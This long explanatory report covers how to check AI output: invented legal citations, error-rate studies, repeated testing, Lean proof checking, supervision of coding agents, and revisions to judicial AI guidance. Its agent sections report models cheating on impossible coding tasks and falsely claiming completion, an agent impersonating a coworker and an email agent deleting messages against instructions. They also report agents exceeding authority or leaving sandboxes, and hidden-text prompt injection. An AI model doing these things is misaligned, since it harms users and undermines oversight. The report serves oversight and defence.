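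A Delaware case shows how easily people can mistake checking a quotation for checking what its source says. In January 2026, lawyers in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief that they had revised with an AI tool, and their opponents pointed out false quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the lawyers filed a correction that, according to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited one decision for a general principle about company managers' financial interests, although that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

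The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and had to pay $2,500 himself.

Additional reviewers often miss these errors. Folsom's *Bogus AI Generated Case Citations* describes a Maine case in which several lawyers at one firm missed AI errors while drafting and proofreading. The judge read the sources cited in the filing and in the firm's list of corrections, and found unsupported propositions, quotations she could not locate, and wrong page numbers. The District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had signed filings with invented and misdescribed legal authority. Nurses who check each other's medicines have the same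 difficulty if nobody works out the dose independently.

### Current error rates

The rate at which models invent citations has not fallen steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. Early versions of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. These figures count only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match the reference, so they leave out misquotations and misreadings.

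A document usually cites many cases, so even a low rate of invented citations can leave many documents with at least one. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 94% chance of containing an invented case at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at GPT-4o's and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower all three figures. A lawyer who stopped looking up cases in 2024 would have taken a considerable risk even then, and a larger one a year later.

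The lookups have also become slower, because newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. Half the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other decisions. For the GPT-4o version that cited the most obscure cases, half had more than 105.

A study of Thai law gives figures for models of late 2026. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models legal questions that they had to answer from memory and checked the cited sections against the statute book. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version with further legal training invented 11.1%. Of the 19,815 citations the models invented, 82% named a law that does not exist, and two small Nemotron models produced most of those. The other 18% cited a nonexistent section of a real law, so a reader who confirmed only that the law exists would have missed them.

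When the models had a search tool, how often they invented citations depended on whether they used it. Before relying on any citation in a chatbot's answer, a user should therefore look for signs that it searched.

AI tools that search for sources can still misread them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation of commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, though they have changed since then.

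In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The answers came from the assistants of mid-2025, several model generations ago, so the rates are out of date. But as in the legal evidence, a reader who only looked for false facts would have missed many of the faults.

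Some authors still cite sources without opening them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Looking up the references would have caught all of these. The increase may be due more to the number of authors who now write with AI than to how often the models invent things.

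### One right answer is weak evidence

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) shows how misleading it can be to judge a new model by asking it a few questions, as many people do. The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

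Out of every 100 questions, the model would fail about three on a single try and about 14 at some point. The other 11 or so are questions it gets right when a user tests it, then gets wrong on another occasion or with slightly different wording. If a user has tried a question once and got the right answer, there is roughly a one in nine chance that it is one of these.

A user needs to repeat a test both with the same prompt and with changes to details that should not matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes a model's stability under these two kinds of repetition. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, one try has a 20% chance of exposing the weakness, and five tries have a 67% chance. But if the model is always right with one wording and wrong with another, repeating the first wording will never expose the weakness.

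Question format can have a very large effect on small models' scores. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 formats, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The smallest model it describes averaged 61%, but its score varied by 26 points across formats. Results from a single format were also an unreliable guide to which questions were hard for this model, with a reliability of 0.36 out of a possible 1. Combining all 32 formats raised this to 0.95.

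Kelly and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate the gap for everyday use, because they chose questions that a model had already answered wrongly. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Someone who asks a chatbot to read charts or photographs therefore has more reason to test it than someone who asks it to summarise emails.

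### Does constant checking teach people to trust AI?

In *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* (June 2026), Michael Rowe, who writes about AI in education, argues that advice to check everything might unintentionally increase students' trust in AI if good models rarely fail in front of them. The hope is that students who keep checking will discover for themselves that AI is fallible, but that requires errors they can catch. As models improve, the remaining errors are rare and plausible, and they tend to fall where students are least able to check. A student who checks and finds nothing becomes a little more trusting, even when she has missed an error.

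Rowe also expects the habit of checking to fade. He calls this an extinction schedule, after the psychological finding that people and animals stop doing something once it no longer brings a reward. He contrasts checking AI with trusting a satnav, whose mistakes are quickly obvious and waste perhaps ten minutes. A student who checks a chatbot puts in real effort and usually gets no sign that it was worthwhile.

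In an invented example, a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but the share of errors that the user catches falls from 90% to 30%. If she checks 100 answers from each model, she would expect to catch nine errors from the old model and fewer than one from the new. There is a 55% chance that she would catch none from the new model.

Her checks catch only 30% of errors, which limits what she can conclude from finding none. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n tries, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Her 100 clean checks suggest that the new model makes errors she can catch less than 3% of the time. Since those are only 30% of its errors, its real error rate could be as high as 10%, no better than the old model's. If she knew this, she would not treat a clean record as proof of accuracy. Some of her growing trust is still justified, because in this example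 the new model really is better.

Rowe offers no data, and the available evidence is mixed. Some Americans surveyed by Kelley and colleagues stopped checking as their trust grew, and the 1993 flight simulation produced the same decline in checking when people had other work to do. But two-thirds of the estimates in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did not change after feedback. People who change their minds so rarely may not become more trusting each time a check finds no error.

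His premise that crude errors are disappearing holds less well in law than in general. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than GPT-4o had, so a lawyer who looked up each case would have caught more errors with the newer model. Lawyers also have a reason to check apart from what checking teaches them, since a single invented case can lead to a fine and damage their reputation.

Rowe still wants students to check AI answers. He would teach them to recognise which claims they can check independently, and have them practise in settings where they find out whether their checks worked. A teacher could do this by planting errors and revealing them afterwards, as airport security does with images of weapons.

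### Tests to repeat with each release

Even a thorough review can miss errors in AI-assisted work. In *Generative AI for Research*, a postgraduate course at the University of Cape Town, Shock (2026) warns that the course materials, which he made partly with Claude, may still contain errors after review, particularly in links, citations and statistics. Users can also run known-answer tests, make spot checks, compare models and retest. These four practices don't depend on assumptions about where a particular model goes wrong, so users can keep them from one release to the next.

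A known-answer test is a set of tasks that the user already has the right answers to and reruns on each new model. A lawyer might include *Lewis v. Brown & Root* and ask whether the court upheld or reversed the penalty. The test provides the feedback that Rowe finds missing, because the user learns every time whether the model was right, without having to spot a plausible error herself.

A small set of test tasks can reliably detect only large changes. Suppose a user keeps 20 tasks that her old model handled correctly. If the new model fails 10% of such tasks, there is an 88% chance that it will fail at least one of the 20. If it fails 2%, the chance is only 33%. A clean result on 20 tasks is therefore a reason to keep using the model with the usual checks, but not a reason to drop them.

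The choice of tasks matters more than the number. A user tends to collect the mistakes she remembers from the old model, but the new one may make different mistakes. Searchers who practised on planted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os. She can reduce this problem by including ordinary tasks as well as past failures, and by adding each new error that gets past her. Keeping the answers off the internet also helps, since a model may have learned published ones in training.

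A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI agent that saves a test for deceptive behaviour under a filename that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This matters most to people who study whether a model misbehaves. Recognising a test cannot give a model a fact it does not know, but it might make the model more careful than usual. The user can avoid most of the problem by reusing real tasks from her past work, in her usual wording and without calling them a test.

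A spot check means examining a sample of the answers thoroughly rather than skimming them all. The user should pick part of the sample at random, because checking only answers that look suspicious won't reveal errors that look right. Under the 3/n rule, if she thoroughly checks 30 random answers and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 10%, and with 300 it is probably below 1%. Checking 300 answers is much more work than most individuals can manage, but an office can pool its results.

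Checking one model's answers against a second model's works well only if the two make different errors. Suppose each model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only two or three questions. A user who looks up only the answers on which they disagree would do about 95 lookups and catch nearly all of the first model's errors. If the models share half their errors and give the same wrong answers, she would do 50 lookups and catch 25 of the first model's errors. She would miss the other 25, which would seem more reliable because the models agreed.

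Bowkis and colleagues expect related AI systems to make correlated errors because they share training methods, data, and sometimes the same underlying model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models about 119 philosophical positions, ten times each. Two different models disagreed 22% of the time on average, and a model disagreed with its own earlier answers 13% of the time. All eight models agreed on 53 of the positions. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because philosophical positions have no answer key. They still suggest that a second opinion from another model is only somewhat more independent than asking the same model again. Claude Opus 5 contradicted itself only 5% of the time, so asking it twice would reveal little.

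Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to look something up, while agreement is a weak reason not to.

The known-answer tests help only if the user reruns them when the model changes, and companies do not always announce changes. She could therefore also run them on a fixed date each month and whenever she changes a setting such as thinking or web search. Retesting can also show that a check is no longer needed. If her chatbot has given real references in several rounds of tests with different wordings, she can spend less time confirming that sources exist and more time confirming that they support the claim. She should still keep some references in the test, given how GPT-5.1 compared with GPT-4o.

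### Answers the user cannot judge

Known-answer tests and spot checks require somebody who can tell correct answers from wrong ones, and many people ask a chatbot because they cannot. Liu and colleagues point out that people without a lawyer have the most to gain from AI's help with legal documents and are the least able to detect its mistakes. They often have no access to commercial legal databases, and some do not know that AI can invent cases. They can use a free database to confirm that many cases exist, but deciding whether a case supports their argument takes much of the legal knowledge they lack.

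Bowkis and colleagues explain why the remaining errors may be especially hard to find. They write about AI systems that do safety research on future AI systems, but several of their reasons apply to any expert work. Developers train models partly on approval from human judges, which rewards answers that look correct to those judges, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no human expert would make, and reviewers do not think to look for them. Eventually an AI's argument may be too difficult for any human to follow.

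Tasks can be divided into crisp ones, like running a program's tests, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, like judging what a research paper implies, on which reasonable experts can disagree. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement is systematically flawed, because additional reviewers would repeat the same mistake.

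Users also cannot rely on the model to report that it has failed a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Both models have since had successors, and the tests deliberately used difficult or impossible tasks. Still, the results are a reason to ask for evidence behind a report of success, such as test output, even when the user cannot follow the work itself.

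In many fields, later events correct errors that reviewers missed. An engineer who cannot follow a calculation can load a model of the bridge until it breaks. This does not help when the first failure does the damage, as with a wrong drug dose or a missed deadline for filing a lawsuit. In those cases a user can still check the parts she understands, such as whether the sources exist and the sums add up. For high-stakes matters, Gradient Institute's guide advises asking a qualified person whether the whole answer is right.

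### Proofs that a computer checks

Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false mathematical proofs among the errors that current models make, and specialists can take months to read a long proof. A proof assistant, such as the widely used program Lean, can check it instead. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks each step and accepts the proof only if it has no gaps, however long it is and whoever wrote it.

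Because Lean's kernel checks the proof, nobody needs to read it, even if it runs to thousands of lines. A person still has to confirm that the proof uses no unproved assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions a proof depends on, and the list shows whether the author has used Lean's standard placeholder for a missing step. The person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The kernel cannot help with this, because it checks the proof against the statement as written.

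A small slip in the statement can make a hard problem trivial. In 1948 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top:

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. If somebody enters the formula in Lean and declares all the letters to be natural numbers, division rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. Then x = y = z = 2 works for every n from 5 upwards, since it gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would correctly accept a proof a few lines long, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture.

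A mathematician can catch this with a known-answer test. Since 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 is 3/2 and not 4/5, a formal statement that accepts x = y = z = 2 for n = 5 is wrong. The statement and the definitions it uses are usually far shorter than the proof, so it is practical to read them carefully. The reader has to understand the subject and preferably should not be the person or AI system that wrote the formal version.

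Lawyers can similarly automate part of their checking. An ordinary program can confirm that a citation leads to the named case and that the quoted words appear in the decision, though complications such as omitted words make quotations harder to match. No formal language exists in which a program could prove that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* supports an argument, so a lawyer still has to read the case.

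## Supervising AI agents: from approving each step to limiting access, 2024 to 2026

The first safety rule for users of agents was to check each action before the agent took it, because an agent acts while it works. If it deletes the wrong folder at step 12, reading its report after step 60 does not bring the folder back. A lawyer using a chatbot, by contrast, can read each cited case before she files, and if she catches a mistake she loses only time.

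### The loop and the permission prompt

A language model only produces text, so developers make an agent by running the model in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

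The harness is an ordinary program that sits between the model's request and the action, so it can stop and ask the user first, which is called a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code was originally read-only by default and asked before it changed a file or ran most commands. It didn't ask before running a few commands that it could recognise as harmless, such as one that displays a file.

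Approving every action works if there are few enough actions to read, the user understands them, and she is still paying attention when a dangerous one appears. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that human approval was workable for Claude Code because the average user was a developer who could read commands. Most users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, cannot read commands, so Anthropic ran the agent's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, instead of depending on users' judgement.

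### What users did with the prompts

Even developers stopped reading the permission prompts. Anthropic noticed this approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code, and its usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would approve. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Claude presents each plan once, in plain language, and users can usually tell whether it describes what they wanted. The two rates measure different things, because people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety.

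Many users also reduced the number of permission prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so roughly twice as often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on an Anthropic study from February 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, gives the interruption rates as about 9% of turns for experienced users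 and 5% for new ones. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs. Watching works only if the user notices a problem, which becomes harder as the commands get more elaborate and several agents run at once.

Anthropic could not tell from the usage data how many dangerous commands people approved, so it had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check.

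| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. As research on automation complacency would predict, the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

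The testers worked in a practice environment where a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about, so people working on their own code would probably catch more of these commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check its default. Even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

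### Software that approves for the user

Anthropic introduced the automatic check, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it did so because nobody could start a large task and walk away when every file change and command brought up a prompt. Some people switched the permission checks off altogether, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations.

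Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read and search files without approval. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits. A second AI model judges almost everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those cannot sway it. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

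In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated a loosely related request as consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the checking model treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the project's history, which the user had not mentioned. Automatic approval therefore gives users a new reason to be precise. A request such as "Tidy the description of this change and leave its history alone" gives the agent and the checking model much less to interpret.

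In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anybody who carefully checked every action. The August experiment suggests that few people do, at least after the first few dozen prompts. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

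Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review.

The old rule of approving each step still applies to important work. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work involves other teams. In a July 2026 interview, the Claude Code team told Willison that people still review critical changes by hand, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's outer layers. These users decide in advance which actions to review, and they may well read a permission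 prompt properly if it appears only five times a week.

### Reviewing more work than people can read

If nobody approves an agent's steps, people can still check the result. In software, the usual check is code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of proposed changes. The total volume of proposed changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

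| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. The volume of changes tripled and the share that no person reviewed nearly tripled, so by a rough calculation the number of unreviewed changes rose ninefold.

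Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A team also reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The finding is compatible both with AI reviewers replacing people successfully and with errors that take more than a few weeks to surface.

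This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and it gave the researchers access to its records. Public projects show a milder version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

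A reviewer can also read everything and still not make the decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. At a point where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one of them, and the analysts went with that choice 86% of the time. With two equally attractive choices and no influence from the agent, about half would have matched. The choices were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a person who wants a decision to be her own would do better to write down her preference before reading the agent's recommendation.

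### Errors that enter early

If people check only the end result, most of an agent's work can also build on a mistake that nobody has noticed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Half of those mistakes happened in the first 18% of the run, and the typical gap between the mistake and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run.

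Most of the mistakes were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. Permission prompts are a poor defence against these because the commands that follow from a bad plan often look harmless.

In 72% of the runs, the agents could have noticed the error before the run failed because something in the record contradicted it, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error.

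Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Claude, an AI model, did the classifying for this study. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin earlier than they had in 37 of those. This is consistent with the study's definition, but Claude may have misplaced some origins. The runs also come from systems older than the models of 2026. Because every run failed, they cannot show how often agents go wrong.

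If ordinary runs resemble these, the best time to check on the agent is early. A single check a quarter of the way through would come after at least half of the damaging mistakes had happened, and usually well before they caused a failure. Users can check even earlier by reading the plan before work starts, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans. For Fable 5, whose runs can last hours, Anthropic recommends checking on the agent at intervals.

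### Limiting what the agent can reach

A user can also write rules for the agent, but they work only if the agent remembers and obeys them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed the record to fit the model's memory. The agent began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

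SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents went beyond the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate may be different for everyday errands.

If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm, because the mail server would have rejected the deletion request. Anthropic calls this approach containment, as opposed to supervision. Ordinary users can set four limits of this kind.

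A sandbox is a closed-off area in which the agent works. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, and it blocks the network unless the user allows a connection. The operating system enforces these limits. The agent no longer has to ask permission for actions that stay inside the sandbox, and Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

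Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. In Cowork, the user picks the folder the agent may use, and a folder can be read-only, open to changes, or open to changes but not deletion. An agent that summarises invoices needs only read-only access.

Backups limit the damage from actions the agent can still take, but they are better for recovering files than for completing a failed task. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to their state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Backups also can't recall emails the agent has already sent.

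The last limit is never to give one agent all three of private data, content from strangers and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent may mistake text in a web page or email for an instruction. If it can also read the user's private files and send messages, it could follow that instruction and send the files to somebody else. Taking away any one of the three prevents this. For example, a user might have one agent research a topic on the web without access to her files, and another write the report from her files without access to the network. This is slower, because she has to copy the results from one to the other herself.

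| Safeguard | Works only if |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts | The user notices the dangerous request |
| Automatic approval | A second model judges the request correctly |
| Written instructions to the agent | The model remembers and follows them |
| Limits on access | The software enforces the limit and the user has set it correctly |

The first three depend on a person's attention or on the kinds of mistakes a particular model makes, so a new model generation can change how well they work. An access limit applies equally to careless and careful models, so an agent blocked from a folder still cannot open it after a model update.

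### What a stronger agent can do with the same access

Capability still matters when access is limited, because setting a limit requires guessing what an agent could do within it. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in a program he was writing, then leaving his desk. When he came back, he saw his own Firefox open and go to the faulty page, and then a Safari window open. He had not told the agent to use a browser and had not thought it could control one in that way. This did no harm, but weaker models had been able to do much less with the same permissions.

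Anthropic's engineers write that less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Some Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task. The established isolation tools Anthropic uses have mostly been dependable, and the component that failed in its most serious incident was one it had written itself. A user without security training is therefore probably safer with the limits built into her operating system, such as a separate account for the agent, than with restrictions she has made herself.

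People also tend to extend an agent's access as it improves. Anthropic would have refused a year earlier, its engineers write, to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and by May 2026 this was routine. They divide the risk into two parts:

expected loss = chance of a failure × damage it could do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with access to one folder makes a damaging mistake once in 1,000 tasks and can do at most $500 of damage each time. The expected loss is at most 50 cents per task. A newer version fails only once in 5,000 tasks, so the user gives it access to the company's shared drive, where a failure could cost up to $100,000. The maximum expected loss rises 40-fold to $20 per task, even though the new agent fails a fifth as often.

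An agent's access can also expand without the user changing any settings. A tool installed on the user's own computer stays the same until the user updates it, but Anthropic warns that an online service connected to an agent can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. Permission to contact a website covers everything the agent can do there, including features the site adds later. The access list therefore needs review from time to time, not only when the model changes.

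Isolating an agent can also make it harder to monitor. Companies that wanted to use Cowork asked why their security software could not see inside its virtual machine. The barrier that confined the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring.

### What the agent does not mention

Limiting an agent's access does not help when the agent stays within its permissions but the user gets a misleading report. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in the records of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter shut down the agent directing the others, and the harness (the software running the agents) then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A user who reads only the final answer may never learn that the filter stopped the work.

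An omission in an agent's report is harder to catch than a false statement, because it gives the reader nothing to look up. Suppose an agent has to add up a year's expenses from twelve monthly files, but the August file is missing and the report doesn't mention it. The arithmetic is right but the total is too low, and reading the report more carefully would not reveal this. A user who knows there should be twelve files can ask how many the agent opened and compare the answer with the log of actions, which the harness records whatever the model writes.

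Telling the agent to list everything it could not open or finish is also sensible. Like other instructions that make up for a model's weakness, this one needs retesting with each release. Counting the files remains worthwhile with any model, since people can lose files too.

Some agents have the opposite fault and ask too often. The Anthropic guide to Fable 5.2 addresses this in its advice on piled-up caution. The guide also has a section for people who approve steps as the agent works or whose standing instructions contain approval rules. It suggests, among other changes, deleting parts of the notes and rules that agents carry with them.

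Unnecessary approval requests make supervision less safe because they use up attention that users will need for the important ones. The testers who had already seen 50 prompts caught only about one dangerous command in 20. Users can drop a general rule such as "check with me before changing anything", written after an older agent overwrote a file, once a sandbox and a backup protect their files. They should keep the rule about asking before emailing clients, which they would want even with a perfect model.

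## How professions keep their AI rules up to date, 2023 to 2026

The owner of an agent can delete a standing rule as soon as a sandbox makes it unnecessary, but a professional body has to draft the change, get a committee to approve it, and notify everyone who read the old version. Judges, lawyers and journal editors have revised their AI rules since 2023 and published the results, so anyone can compare the wording.

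### Three versions of the guidance for judges

The judiciary of England and Wales issued its first AI rules, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023), in December 2023. According to *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the judiciary described the guidance as a first step and promised to review it as the technology developed. The judiciary published second and third versions under the same title in April and October 2025.

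All three versions require judges to check anything an AI tool gives them before relying on it, keep private information out of public chatbots, and take personal responsibility for whatever goes out in their name, though other passages changed between versions.

| Passage | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots named as examples | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Bing Chat | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Meta AI | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Meta AI |
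| Tools to treat as able to publish what a judge types | All AI tools | All public AI tools | All public AI tools |
| Paid subscriptions | Use one if you have it, as generally more secure | Same | Dropped |
| Legal research | Poor for finding things you cannot verify | Same | Same, and check final material against authoritative sources |
| Underlying documents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Judges must always read them |
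| Legal analysis | Current public chatbots are not convincing | Same | Same |

The April revision was mostly a response to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which had become available on judges' devices with a promise that the data would stay private. The judiciary therefore narrowed its warning about "all AI tools" to public ones. It also told judges to inform people without lawyers that they are responsible for what they submit to the court.

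In October the judiciary removed the section on Copilot Chat and added most of the new steps for checking. It also warned about "white text", which people cannot see because it matches the background but which can contain instructions for an AI tool reading the document.

Product names went out of date fastest. Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat as Copilot a month before the first version of the guidance for judges appeared. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, but the April 2025 version still included instructions for Google Bard.

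The October announcement, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), gave judges a poor idea of what was new in the guidance. It presented the reminder to keep private information out of public tools and the details of where to report a leak as further advice on confidentiality, although both had been in the guidance since 2023. It did not mention the new duty to read the underlying documents or the removal of the advice on paid subscriptions.

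### Which passages changed most

Leaving out the glossary, product names and small changes of phrasing, the two revisions made about 19 changes.

| Kind of passage | April 2025 | October 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about what AI can and cannot do | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Steps for checking | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Duties, including confidentiality and security | 4 | 4 | 8 |

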